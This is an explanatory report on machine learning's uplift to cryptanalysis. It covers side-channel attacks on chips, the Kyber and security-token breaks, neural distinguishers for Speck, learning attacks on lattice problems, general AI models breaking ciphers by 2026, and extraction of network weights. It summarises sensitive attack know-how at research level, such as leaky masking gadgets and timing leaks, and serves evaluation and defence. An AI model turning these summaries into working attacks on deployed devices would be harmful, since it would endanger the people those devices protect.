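Most of the networks described so far attacked the same chip that supplied their profiling traces. Golder, Das and colleagues (2019) point out in *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack* that the ASCAD and DPA contest traces each come from a single device. A real attacker has to train on a copy of the victim's device, so the published trace counts apply only if the model is portable, meaning it still works on another chip of the same type.

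### Training on one chip and attacking its twin

Golder and colleagues ran the same encryption, with the same message and key, on 30 microcontrollers of one 8-bit type from two production batches. At a given moment in the trace, both the typical reading and its spread varied from chip to chip. They attributed this to differences in how the chips and circuit boards were manufactured and packaged.

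Such differences cause errors in a model's predictions. Suppose each 1 in a byte adds one unit to the reading, and readings from the victim's chip are all one unit higher. A model trained on the other chip then mistakes a byte with four 1s for a byte with five. It makes the same mistake on every trace, so averaging many traces doesn't remove it.

Golder and colleagues trained a perceptron on four of the chips and tested it on the others, using a single trace per attempt. On some chips it predicted the right byte value only about 8% of the time. The worst results came from the other batch and from chips in the same batch that happened to differ a lot. The team's earlier study used only a few chips from one batch, and the researchers now call its results very optimistic.

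Most of the gap closed when the researchers compressed the traces into principal components before training on several chips. Accuracy then averaged 99.43% over all 30 chips and was at least 89% on each. This combination beat a convolutional network trained on four chips by about 20% on average. It also outperformed the network on traces shifted by up to 50 samples, after the researchers realigned them with dynamic time warping, which stretches one recording to match another.

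The target was easy, though. It was an 8-bit chip running AES without masking, and Golder and colleagues say designers now choose such chips less often for encryption. Even the bad result of 8% is about 20 times better than blind guessing, so an attacker with several traces could probably still recover the byte. Poor portability hinders the attacker most when only one trace is available, for instance because the device changes its key after every session.

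Panoff and colleagues cite work in which a trained model needed about 800 extra traces to adapt to a new device, while a model built from scratch needed about 50,000. Retraining normally requires traces with a known key, which the victim's device doesn't supply, so this mainly helps an attacker who owns a copy of the new device and wants to save time. Golder and colleagues list four earlier studies that transferred template attacks between devices, so Panoff and colleagues are wrong to write that classical attacks cannot transfer at all.

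There is also some evidence from harder targets, because the accuracy figures given earlier for Google's GPAM came from a second chip.

### Noisier processors and dedicated hardware

An 8-bit chip handles one byte at a time, while a 32-bit processor can handle four and a hardware AES circuit often handles all 16 bytes of a block. When an attacker targets one byte, the others processed with it act as noise, even if the measuring equipment is perfect.

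The Hamming-weight rule gives a rough estimate of this effect. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a variance of 1/4, so the eight bits of the target byte contribute a variance of 2. Three other random bytes add a noise variance of 6, which limits the signal-to-noise ratio to 2/6, or about 0.33. Fifteen other bytes add 30, which limits it to about 0.07. This helps explain the faint signal of AES_HD, the unprotected hardware AES in the earlier comparison. A 32-bit chip running ordinary byte-by-byte AES code doesn't have this protection.

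Hardware designers can add defences that software lacks. Panoff and colleagues describe dual-rail logic, which pairs every gate with one in the opposite state so that power use stays steady. The technique doubles the number of gates, keeps power draw permanently high, and protects less well against attackers who record electromagnetic emissions.

Processor speed is another obstacle. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023), written with side-channel specialists Lejla Batina and Stjepan Picek, says that simple power analysis of even a 1 GHz embedded processor takes tens of thousands of traces and a high-end oscilloscope. Someone with that much physical access to a server has easier ways to attack it. The article adds that experts widely consider power attacks infeasible outside especially exposed devices such as smartcards. One exception is Hertzbleed, which exploits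 processors that change speed with power use to turn a power leak into a timing leak that an attacker can measure remotely.

### The Kyber episode

In early 2023, a laboratory result on a masked chip became a news story about AI breaking cryptography. The target was Kyber, the post-quantum key-exchange scheme that NIST, the US standards agency, selected in July 2022 and that later became ML-KEM. SecurityWeek's *AI Helps Crack NIST-Recommended Post-Quantum Encryption Algorithm* said Kyber "has been broken" and suggested that AI might threaten encryption before quantum computers do.

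Elena Dubrova, Kalle Ngo and Joel Gärtner of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm had attacked one program that runs Kyber. After decrypting a message, a device running Kyber encrypts it again to check for tampering, which requires converting a 256-bit secret into another form. The masked program converted the secret one bit at a time. For each bit of each share, it wrote sixteen 1s if the bit was 1 and sixteen 0s if it was 0.

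A difference of 16 in Hamming weight is a very strong signal. When leakage is faint, the information it reveals grows with the square of the signal's amplitude, so this pattern could reveal up to 256 times as much as handling the bit once. According to Cloudflare, researchers pointed out this weakness in 2016 and warned about it for masked Kyber in 2020.

The KTH team did not claim a fundamentally new attack. They trained the network for six shares by starting from the one for five, which had started from the one for four, and so on. They also varied the encrypted message between runs to move bits to positions where they leaked more. The table shows how often this recovered the whole secret, according to Cloudflare. The last column gives the accuracy per bit that would produce each result if errors were independent and equally likely for all 256 bits.

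| Shares | Attack traces | Whole secret recovered | Accuracy per bit this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.12% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 78% | 99.90% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.5% | 98.0% |
| 6 | 20 | 87% | 99.95% |

A network that gets each bit of a 256-bit message right 99% of the time gets the whole message right in only about 8% of attempts. SC Media's *Post-quantum algorithm vulnerable to side channel attacks* repeated the team's figure of more than 99% for extracting message bits, which readers could mistake for the success rate on whole messages.

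The table also shows that masking helped little. Going from two shares to six raised the number of traces from four to 20, a factor of about 1.5 for each added share, although the success rates differ slightly. Masking needs noise to work, and this chip's leakage had too little noise for the extra shares to add much protection.

The conditions also favoured the attack. The team slowed the 32-bit processor to 24 MHz. They trained on 150,000 traces recorded under a single key pair, whereas a web connection normally uses a Kyber key pair once and discards it. Some applications keep long-term keys, so this limits the attack but does not rule it out. The traces came in equal numbers from five versions of the program, which used two, three, four, five and six shares. Cloudflare thinks it unlikely that anyone would sell a device that lets an attacker switch between these versions.

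Dustin Moody, who led NIST's post-quantum project, rejected the headlines. He said the paper concerned a particular implementation and would not affect standardisation, as O'Shea reported in *Moody*. He added that researchers have published side-channel attacks on nearly every algorithm. He told SC Media that a side-channel attack can in principle kill an algorithm, but that this one exploited no flaw in Kyber's design.

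Velvindron (2023) opened a thread called *Attack on CRYSTALS-Kyber* on NIST's public forum, and the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen gave the most technical answer. Saarinen blamed "one very leaky encoding gadget" and suggested placing more than one random masking bit in each word the chip handles, which would make the attack much less effective with almost no loss of speed. Saarinen also mentioned another paper, in which Guo and colleagues attacked the same flaw in a different way.

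KTH's *Researchers found leak in cryptographic algorithm* (2023) was more careful than the press in describing what had broken, which was an implementation, but less careful about the implications. It quoted Ngo as saying that AI-assisted analysis could "grant superpowers to a hacker". The published results don't establish that, because they lack a classical baseline. Ledger Donjon's *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768* describes a classical attack that recovers part of the long-term key from a two-share version of the same family of code. The two attacks target different secrets, so comparing them doesn't measure how much machine learning helped, but the Donjon attack does show that older methods could defeat this masking.

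### Post-quantum implementations since 2023

Researchers have since attacked better-protected versions. In *A Side-Channel Attack on a Masked Hardware Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber*, Ji and Dubrova of the KTH group presented the first attack on a protected version built as a dedicated circuit. In *A Side-Channel Attack on a Bitsliced Higher-Order Masked CRYSTALS-Kyber Implementation*, Wang, Brisfors and Dubrova attacked software that processes many bits in parallel, which usually makes side-channel attacks harder. They again found the weakness in a conversion step, the one that changes one kind of masking into another.

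*Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (Purnal, 2024) showed that some compiler settings turn harmless source code in the unmasked reference implementation into a program whose running time depends on the secret. A product can therefore leak even if its programmer wrote correct code. An attack program on the same laptop recovered an ML-KEM-512 key in about 10 minutes from timing alone, without power measurements. Peter Schwabe, one of Kyber's designers, worked with Purnal on a patch, and the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein immediately asked whether other compiler settings would undo it.

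*SoK: Reassessing Side-Channel Vulnerabilities and Countermeasures in PQC Implementations* (Dobias, Rezaeezade and colleagues, 2025) surveyed attacks and defences, and set out to identify the most vulnerable components of these implementations and the parts that nobody had yet examined. Moody told SC Media that research during the NIST competition found that well-protected Kyber ran at about half the speed of the unprotected version. That slowdown gives manufacturers a reason to protect it lightly.

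### Sold products that researchers have broken

Public breaks of commercial security chips show how much machine learning helps real attackers better than any benchmark does, because the researchers had to find the weakness themselves. Two well-documented cases come from NinjaLab, a French security company, and involve small tokens that people use to log in to online accounts. The token proves its identity with an ECDSA signature, so anyone who extracts its private key for an account can make a working clone for that account.

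| | Google Titan key | YubiKey 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2021 | 2024 |
| Maker of the chip | NXP | Infineon |
| Time with the victim's token | about 10 hours | a few minutes of recording, under an hour in all by estimate |
| Signatures recorded | a few thousand | about 40 for each successful attack |
| Analysis afterwards | about 6 hours | about 24 hours, mostly by hand |
| Decisive tools | clustering and lattice reduction | grouping signals by their timing, then a search over candidates |

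In *A Side Journey To Titan*, Roche, Lomné and colleagues (2021) found that the chip leaked scattered bits of the new secret number used for each signature. They sorted the recordings into two groups with mixture fitting, the classical technique that was slowest in the simulations of masked devices described earlier, and recovered about 27 bits per signature with 99% accuracy. They then combined thousands of these partial leaks into the private key using lattice reduction, a mathematical method for finding small solutions to systems of equations.

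Roche and colleagues reasonably call their clustering step unsupervised machine learning, but it fits bell curves with a decades-old method, and the attack didn't need a neural network. Because clustering needs no labels, the researchers could sort recordings from the victim's chip without transferring a classifier trained on another chip.

Finding the leak took far longer than exploiting it. The researchers first found a smartcard with a very similar chip on which they could load keys they chose. They then searched for a signal for several months, with many failed attempts, before finding it in a part of the recording they had not looked at closely. Their equipment cost about $12,000.

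Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* that one arithmetic step in Infineon's cryptographic library takes slightly different amounts of time depending on the secret number. The library hid that number behind a random mask, but the 32-bit mask was too short to prevent the attack. Again, the work began on a card with a similar chip that the researcher controlled. The reference patterns from that card carried over to the YubiKey, although the YubiKey had a different version of the library and slightly different signals. Timing probably varies less between chips than signal strength does, which would make timing leaks carry over more easily than the power leaks that Golder and colleagues studied.

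Roche matched the groups of signals to the reference patterns by eye, which took nearly 24 hours, and estimates that automation would cut the whole analysis to less than an hour. A neural network might do the matching well, but it would have saved one day in a project that spread over two years, with long pauses. Most of the work went into reconstructing how the library does its arithmetic.

The security company NCC Group duplicated the attack after a request in late 2024 (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*). Even so, Roche advises owners to keep using affected tokens, because they protect against phishing and the attack requires physical access, costly equipment and skill.

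Both breaks depended on first understanding the device, which no benchmark tests. ASCAD includes labelled traces and a known weak spot, but these researchers had to find an open twin of the target, infer its algorithm and locate the leak before any statistical tool became useful.

### Certification and defence

Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, accredited laboratories try to break smartcard chips and similar products before a government body certifies them. The laboratories score attacks with the points system described earlier. Saarinen noted in 2023 that these rules already cover machine-learning template attacks, so a laboratory that breaks a chip with a neural network can rate the attack on the same scale as any other.

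Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has gone further and written guidance on the method itself, *Guidelines for Evaluating Machine-Learning based Side-Channel Attack Resistance*. It lists the guide in AIS 46, its collection of rules for evaluators, next to guides for RSA and elliptic-curve implementations. According to another BSI page, the guide will serve as a basis for evaluating implementations. On that page, BSI bases the choice between machine learning and classical methods on which is better in which respect and whether evaluators gain by combining them. A BSI team using AI also won two disciplines of the 2018 challenge at CHES, the main conference on cryptographic hardware, and won the 2020 challenge outright.

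Evaluators missed the Infineon flaw in about 80 high-level certification evaluations over 14 years, by Roche's count, although they can see the source code. Roche found no earlier side-channel analysis of this arithmetic method, and quotes a 2020 paper that considered it safe because nobody had published an attack. An evaluator who trained a network on recordings of that step would probably have noticed the leak, since it was strong. But someone first had to doubt that the step was safe, so machine learning can't be relied on to correct an assumption that evaluators share.

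Where evaluators do test, they get more from deep learning than an outside attacker does, because they have the source code, several chips of the same type to train on, and sometimes the masks. Without the masks, GPAM did no better than guessing on one protected version. Designers can also run such tests on a prototype and fix the weaknesses they find.

Cloudflare's engineers and their co-authors want attacks to become stronger and easier to use because a better attack gives a tighter estimate of how much a device leaks, and an explanation of why it works helps designers choose countermeasures with less overhead. They warned that finding a good model can take weeks on powerful clusters. In 2023 they judged that machine learning was still far from breaking most real-world targets.

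The benefit depends on testing before sale, because many devices can't be fixed afterwards. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, can't update the firmware of tokens it has already sold, and Roche says the libraries in most security chips can't be updated either. Infineon prepared a fix that lengthens the mask, and Yubico moved to its own library in May 2024, but older devices stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

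## Machine learning against the mathematics of ciphers

Every attack described so far depends on a device that leaks. An attack on the cipher's mathematics uses only the algorithm's inputs and outputs, such as messages, their encrypted forms and public keys. The Kyber attacks of 2023 broke particular programs, but a flaw in the algorithm itself would affect every program and chip that runs it, and users would have to switch to another algorithm.

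Uplift is also easier to define here because cryptanalysts report what their attacks require in standard units, usually the number of messages and the amount of computing, counted in encryptions. Anyone can compare a new attack with the best published one without owning the same chip or recording the same traces.

### Distinguishers and reduced-round ciphers

A block cipher such as AES repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, with different key material each time. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. One round hides very little, and each further round hides more. Cryptanalysts therefore attack versions with some rounds left out, called reduced-round ciphers, to find out how many rounds known methods can break. An attack on half the rounds helps designers judge how much safety margin remains, though it doesn't expose anyone's data.

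Most such attacks start from a distinguisher, a procedure that tells the cipher's output from random data more accurately than chance. To test one, a researcher flips a coin for each sample to decide whether to supply real output or random data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A distinguisher for seven rounds helps an attacker find the key of a longer version of the cipher. The attacker guesses the last round's key, undoes that round, and applies the distinguisher to the result. A wrong guess scrambles the data further, so the seven-round pattern shows up only when the guess is right. Evidence from many samples adds up, as with faint side-channel leakage.

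The relevant classical distinguisher is differential. The attacker obtains the encryptions of two messages that differ in a few chosen bits and looks at how the outputs differ. A perfect cipher would make every output difference equally likely, but after a few rounds of a real cipher, some differences are much more common than others.

### A neural network against Speck

Aron Gohr, then at the German agency BSI, applied neural networks to this problem in a paper at the CRYPTO conference in 2019. His target was Speck32/64, a cipher with 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed for small devices. According to *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026), Gohr encrypted message pairs with a fixed difference under random keys and trained a network to tell the resulting pairs from random ones. He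 used a residual network, a design from image recognition.

The classical baseline was unusually strong because a 32-bit block has only 2^32 possible output differences, about 4.3 billion, so Gohr could compute the probability of every one for the chosen input difference. The calculation relies on the Markov assumption that each round's difference depends only on the previous one. The table shows how often each distinguisher was right about a single pair.

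| Rounds of Speck32/64 | Full table of differences | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

These small gains add up over many pairs. Suppose an attacker takes a majority vote over pairs that are either all real or all random, and wants to be right 95% of the time. At seven rounds, the attacker needs about 79 pairs with the difference table and about 48 with the network. At eight rounds, both methods do little better than guessing and need thousands of pairs.

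Gohr then turned the distinguisher into a key-recovery attack. *Improving Differential-Neural Distinguisher Model For DES, Chaskey, and PRESENT* (2022) explains that Gohr reached 11 and 12 rounds by joining the network to two rounds of an ordinary differential attack. The 11-round attack took work equal to about 2^38 (275 billion) encryptions, while the best earlier attack, Itai Dinur's from 2014, took about 2^46. Gohr's attack needed about 1/256 as much computing but only about 1.4 times as many messages.

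Gohr's 12-round attack made a worse tradeoff. It cut the work from about 2^51 encryptions to about 2^43.4, but it needed roughly 16 times as many messages as Dinur's and succeeded only about 40% of the time.

Classical cryptanalysts answered in 2022. Alex Biryukov and colleagues published an 11-round attack, with no machine learning, that recovered the key in seconds.

| Attack on 11 rounds of Speck32/64 | Messages needed | Work, in encryptions |
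|---|---|---|
| Dinur, classical, 2014 | 2^14 (16,000) | 2^46 |
| Gohr, neural, 2019 | 2^14.5 (23,000) | 2^38 |
| Biryukov and colleagues, classical, 2022 | 2^26.7 (109 million) | 2^24.7 |

The 2022 attack takes about 10,000 times less computing time than Gohr's, so machine learning's lead on that measure lasted three years. But the 2022 attack needs almost 5,000 times as many messages, all chosen by the attacker, which is about one in 40 of all the blocks the cipher can encrypt. An attacker who can get only a few thousand encryptions would prefer Gohr's method, while one with unrestricted access to the device would prefer the classical 2022 attack.

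Classical attacks also cover more rounds. Dinur attacked 14 rounds in 2014, though with almost as much computation as trying every key, and Biryukov and colleagues attacked 15. Zhenzhen Bao and colleagues extended the neural attack to 13 rounds in 2022 with a practical amount of computation, and credited the progress mainly to a better classical component around the network. None of these attacks covers the full 22 rounds.

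### What the network had learned

The network beat a complete table of differences, so it must have used information that the table leaves out. Adrien Benamira, David Gerault, Thomas Peyrin and Quan Quan Tan identified that information in 2021.

They found that the network relied on the differences one and two rounds before the end as well as on the final difference. This is possible because half of Speck's state before the last round can be computed from the output without the key. Only the other half depends on the last round key. A classical table keeps only the difference between two outputs, not the outputs themselves, so it loses this information about the earlier rounds.

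Benamira and colleagues tested the explanation by building a distinguisher that used the same information but no neural network. It was about as accurate as Gohr's and ran about as fast. They also replaced most of the deep network with much simpler machine learning and lost little accuracy.

The network's advantage was therefore real, but cryptanalysts could use it in their own methods once they understood it. Gohr's work also showed them that the standard method was missing a signal. A researcher could have found that signal by hand, but nobody had done so in the six years since the NSA published the cipher.

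Researchers have since tried the same approach on other ciphers, with modest gains. *Improved (Related-key) Differential-based Neural Distinguishers for SIMON and SIMECK Block Ciphers* (2022) raised accuracy on two families of small ciphers by giving the network more of what cryptanalysts already know about differences. The 2022 work on DES, Chaskey and PRESENT also raised accuracy and, for DES, extended the distinguisher to more rounds. Others have combined networks with other classical attacks, including linear and integral cryptanalysis, as *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) describes.

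The fairest of these later comparisons concerns Simeck32/64, which has 32 rounds. A team at Xidian University computed the full classical table for up to 13 rounds as a baseline in *Improved Differential-neural Cryptanalysis for Round-reduced Simeck32/64* (2023). The team trained networks for 9 to 12 rounds and reports that they were more accurate than the table at 9 and 10. It also carried out the first practical attacks on 16 and 17 rounds.

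### Learning attacks on lattice problems

Block ciphers use one secret key at both ends. ML-KEM, the standard version of Kyber, uses a public key, and its security depends on a problem called learning with errors. The attacker sees many pairs $(a, b)$, where $a$ is a list of random numbers and

$$b = \langle a, s\rangle + e \pmod q$$

Here $s$ is the secret list, $\langle a, s\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, $e$ is a small random error, and $q$ is the modulus, at which the numbers wrap round to zero. With $q = 17$, a secret of $(3, 5)$ and $a = (4, 2)$, the sum is 22, which wraps round to 5. An error of 1 makes it 6. Without the errors, school algebra could normally recover this secret from two equations. But combining equations also combines their errors, and with hundreds of unknowns the errors soon grow large enough to hide the answer.

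The standard attacks treat the equations as a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and search for unusually short vectors between its points. The computation this search requires grows exponentially with the dimension.

In *SALSA* (2022), Wenger and colleagues instead trained a transformer to predict $b$ from $a$. The secret is the same in every pair, so a network that predicts well must have learned something about it. A separate statistical step then extracts the secret from the network. They also showed that transformers can learn modular arithmetic, which was not obvious because the sum jumps whenever it wraps around the modulus.

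The first version worked only on small problems and needed millions of pairs. *NoMod* (2025) summarises the later versions. The next one, PICANTE, used classical lattice reduction to turn a small number of pairs into a large training set whose structure was easier to learn. VERDE improved that preparation and handled more kinds of secret. The table compares the largest published problems with the smallest ML-KEM standard.

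| Attack or standard | Year | Length of the secret | Kind of secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA | 2022 | 128 | zeros and ones, at most four ones |
| PICANTE | 2023 | 350 | zeros and ones, up to 60 ones |
| VERDE | 2023 | 512 | mostly zeros, with other small values allowed |
| FRESCA | 2024 | 1,024 | zeros and ones, mostly zeros |
| ML-KEM-512 | 2024 | 512 | about 350 of 512 entries not zero |

These attacks solve easier problems than ML-KEM's, despite the length of the secrets. The secrets consist mostly of zeros, which leaves far fewer possibilities. The longest ones also come with a much larger modulus than ML-KEM's 3,329, so the errors are smaller relative to the modulus. Mostly-zero secrets do matter for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data, because some designers proposed using them there to save time.

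In 2024 Wenger and colleagues compared the approaches on the same settings, using Kyber's dimensions and modulus but secrets with only 9 to 11 non-zero entries. SALSA recovered such secrets in 28 to 36 hours, while the standard short-vector attack had recovered none after more than 1,100 hours.

Machine learning did much better than that attack. But the same study also tested Cool & Cruel, which starts from the same lattice reduction, finishes with ordinary statistics instead of a neural network, and recovered the same secrets in about the same time. So most of the gain on these weakened problems comes from the classical preparation and from exploiting the many zeros in the secrets. Neither method works on real ML-KEM keys, which have about 350 non-zero entries instead of 11.

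### General AI systems as cryptanalysts

Specialists designed each of the networks above for one task. By autumn 2026, general AI systems were doing cryptanalysis as researchers do, by proposing ideas and proving theorems.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal research version of its Claude model. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new quantum attack on the kind of problem underlying ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA, while the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. Anthropic published the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

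A panel of outside cryptographers had seen the results two weeks earlier and set out its view in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack applies to module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption faster. The panel gives its running time as roughly

$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured component, $k$ is the number of components, and $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some power of $k$. Suppose for simplicity that the cost were $n^{c\log_2 n}$ with a fixed $c$. At $n = 256$ that is $2^{64c}$, and at $n = 512$ it is $2^{81c}$, so doubling $n$ raises the exponent by 27%. For an attack that is exponential in $n$, doubling $n$ doubles the exponent. That is a very large theoretical improvement.

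The new attack has no practical effect on the standards at present. The panel estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best known attacks need vastly fewer, and even those are infeasible. ML-KEM also gains strength by increasing $k$ while keeping $n$ at 256, whereas the new attack does best when $n$ grows. The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but says it is an open question whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break.

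Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. However, CIRG mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices, also by ordinary computers. These attacks run in slightly less than exponential time and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles.

The uplift from the lattice result depends on how it is measured. Claude produced a major advance on the best published quantum attack in how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem. The uplift for breaking a key in use today is zero, because older attacks need fewer operations.

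AI has also helped with computation. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis, an Anthropic engineer, used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can factor numbers of this kind. Eisele (2026) writes in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics cards, and that the run took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-card time, which implies about 1,100 cards running at once.

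Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that the algorithm was not new. The AI contributed engineering labour, but nobody has published how long a specialist would have needed to adapt the software by hand. Adding more cards won't be enough to factor numbers of the sizes in common use, because the best public algorithm is usually estimated to need tens of billions of times as much work for a 2,048-bit number as for an 896-bit one. Newsroom America also reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind, under human supervision, found two weaknesses in RSA systems with 1,024-bit keys.

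### The weaknesses that two companies found and withheld

In late November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had important unpublished results on code-breaking. Others turned this into a rumour that AI had broken RSA. Over the following ten days, officials and the companies confirmed that there was a discovery but kept its content secret.

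On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The text, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), attributes the warning partly to recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call. The NSA and two other US agencies also said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

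Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery a day later. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who called the discovery "new" and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms now in use. He declined to name them or to say whether quantum computers were involved. He expected the threat to remain a national security matter and did not expect criminals to exploit it.

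*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), posted on December 5, reports that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, discovered flaws in certain algorithms on which internet security relies. Neither company's finding depended on the other's. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and are as old as the algorithms. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and they are unrelated to the November lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

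The companies did not name RSA or any other algorithm. The only public report about RSA-2048, the version common in online finance, comes from the Financial Times. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the research had not broken it, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Bitcoin's price still fell sharply, although no public evidence shows that the findings expose the keys to Bitcoin wallets. On December 6, CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is near.

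The public record allows only a rough estimate of uplift. If the discovery is new and valid, as Whitehouse said, it improves on the best published attack on at least one algorithm. Outsiders can't tell by how much, because there is no public figure for the computing resources the attack needs. The possible range is wide, since the lattice papers are also new and valid but don't reduce the work an attacker has to do today.

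It is also unclear how much the models contributed. The companies' researchers found the weaknesses while testing, and the companies haven't described how the work was divided, how many attempts failed, or how much computing the successful ones took. A fair baseline would be the same researchers working for the same amount of time with an older model. Two separate discoveries make luck less likely, though the companies haven't said whether they found the same weakness.

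The right baseline may also be secret. In the 1970s, IBM's designers and the NSA already knew of differential cryptanalysis, the classical method that Gohr's network improved on, but academics published it only around 1990. An AI discovery could therefore help most attackers a lot without helping an intelligence agency that had already found the same thing. Whitehouse's agency called the discovery new, which is some evidence that no agency had found it before. But that evidence covers only what Britain and its partners knew and were willing to admit.

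The responses are indirect evidence of how severe the weaknesses are. The two companies shortened their own timetable by years, which costs money, so they presumably take the weaknesses seriously. The British agency kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Neither decision shows how much AI added to the urgency that the quantum threat already justified.

AI companies could publish some figures without revealing the attack. CIRG urged them to tell cryptographers what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort each had taken. With that information, outsiders could at least calculate a success rate.

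### Historical ciphers as a natural baseline

Old coded letters make a better test of what AI adds, because people tried to read some of them long before AI could help, and anyone can check a solution. In autumn 2026, people using general AI models solved dozens of these letters.

The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP news report, describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter gave troop positions in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The model took six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, checked the result. He said in October that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September.

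The baseline for this letter is the weeks that decoding it by hand might have taken, not the more than 200 years it went unread. Church pointed out that the traditional methods work but take a lot of time, so historians leave many such ciphers alone. By saving labour and expertise, AI opened up a target that people had neglected rather than one they had failed to break.

Tomokiyo's list gives a stronger comparison, because the same ciphers were available to earlier models. In early 2026, Tomokiyo's blog Cryptiana (2026) reported that an AI system had failed a simple puzzle that replaced each letter with its position in the alphabet. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on old encrypted postcards, which mostly use simple substitution, and found that they could solve selected typical examples. A researcher writing for Vals AI, a company that tests models, spent months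 asking leading models to solve an important unsolved cipher and got no verified solution until Claude Fable 5.1 produced one in September.

The timing suggests that the models were responsible, since the ciphers hadn't changed. But this isn't a controlled comparison, because more people started trying once the first solutions appeared, and prompts differed. For example, the Vals AI researcher encouraged Fable 5.1 by pointing it to the hard mathematics problems it had already solved. A proper test would give every model the same prompt, time and number of attempts, and would count the failures.

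Specialists with their own computer programs are a tougher baseline than a historian working by hand. In 2018 and 2019, a series of challenges tested how short a message could be and still be solved in the Playfair cipher, a 19th-century system that encrypts letters in pairs. Code-breakers solved the 50-letter and 40-letter messages on the day they appeared. The 30-letter message took them almost five months, and the 28-letter one took two months. AI probably helps specialists like these with ordinary historical ciphers mostly by letting them solve more of them.

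Message length also limits every attacker. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26! possible keys, or about 2^88. Each letter of English carries about 3.2 bits less information than a random letter would, which lets a code-breaker rule out wrong keys. A message therefore needs about 28 letters (88 / 3.2) before only one reading is likely to make sense. Below that length several readings fit, and no model can determine which is right. Tomokiyo expects some of the ciphers left on the list to stay unsolved for years, because there is too little related material for AI to work from.

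## Recovering neural network weights through side channels

A trained neural network can itself be the secret an attacker wants. It consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and someone who obtains them can run the network without paying for training. Chips that run neural networks leak information through power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing, as chips that run ciphers do. Researchers have used these leaks to recover up to about ten thousand weights from small boards, while large language models have billions. Almost all attacks on weights use classical statistics, so deep learning has contributed little to this threat.

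### What an attacker might recover

An attacker can aim for different things:

- The architecture is the number, type and size of the network's layers and the way they connect.
- The exact weights are the owner's numbers, correct to the last bit.
- A copy that behaves alike gives the same outputs as the original on the inputs the attacker cares about, whatever its weights are.

Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, drew this distinction in a 2026 post on Computer Architecture Today, the blog of SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). If the original network computes $f(x)$, a thief who only wants its behaviour needs some network $g$ with

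$$g(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ of interest}$$

The weights of $g$ can differ from the owner's because some weights have no effect. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) found weights in an image classifier that were always multiplied by zero. Because the product is always zero, these weights don't leak, and a thief doesn't need them.

Attackers need the architecture before they can recover weights. In every weight attack covered by *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horvath, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), the attacker either recovers the architecture first or already knows it. If the owner deployed a public model unchanged, an attacker who recognises it from its architecture can download the weights instead of extracting them.

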